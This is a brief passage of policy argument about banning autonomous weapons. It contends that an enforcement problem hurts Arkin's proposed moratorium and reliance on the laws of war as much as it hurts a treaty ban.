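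Difficult enforcement is a good reason not to expect a treaty to stop every violation, but a weaker reason to prefer the alternatives, most of which are no easier to enforce. Arkin wanted to rely on the existing laws of war, but he often pointed out that many armies break them. His moratorium has the same problem as a ban, because inspectors who cannot tell whether an army has given up autonomous weapons also cannot tell whether it has paused them.
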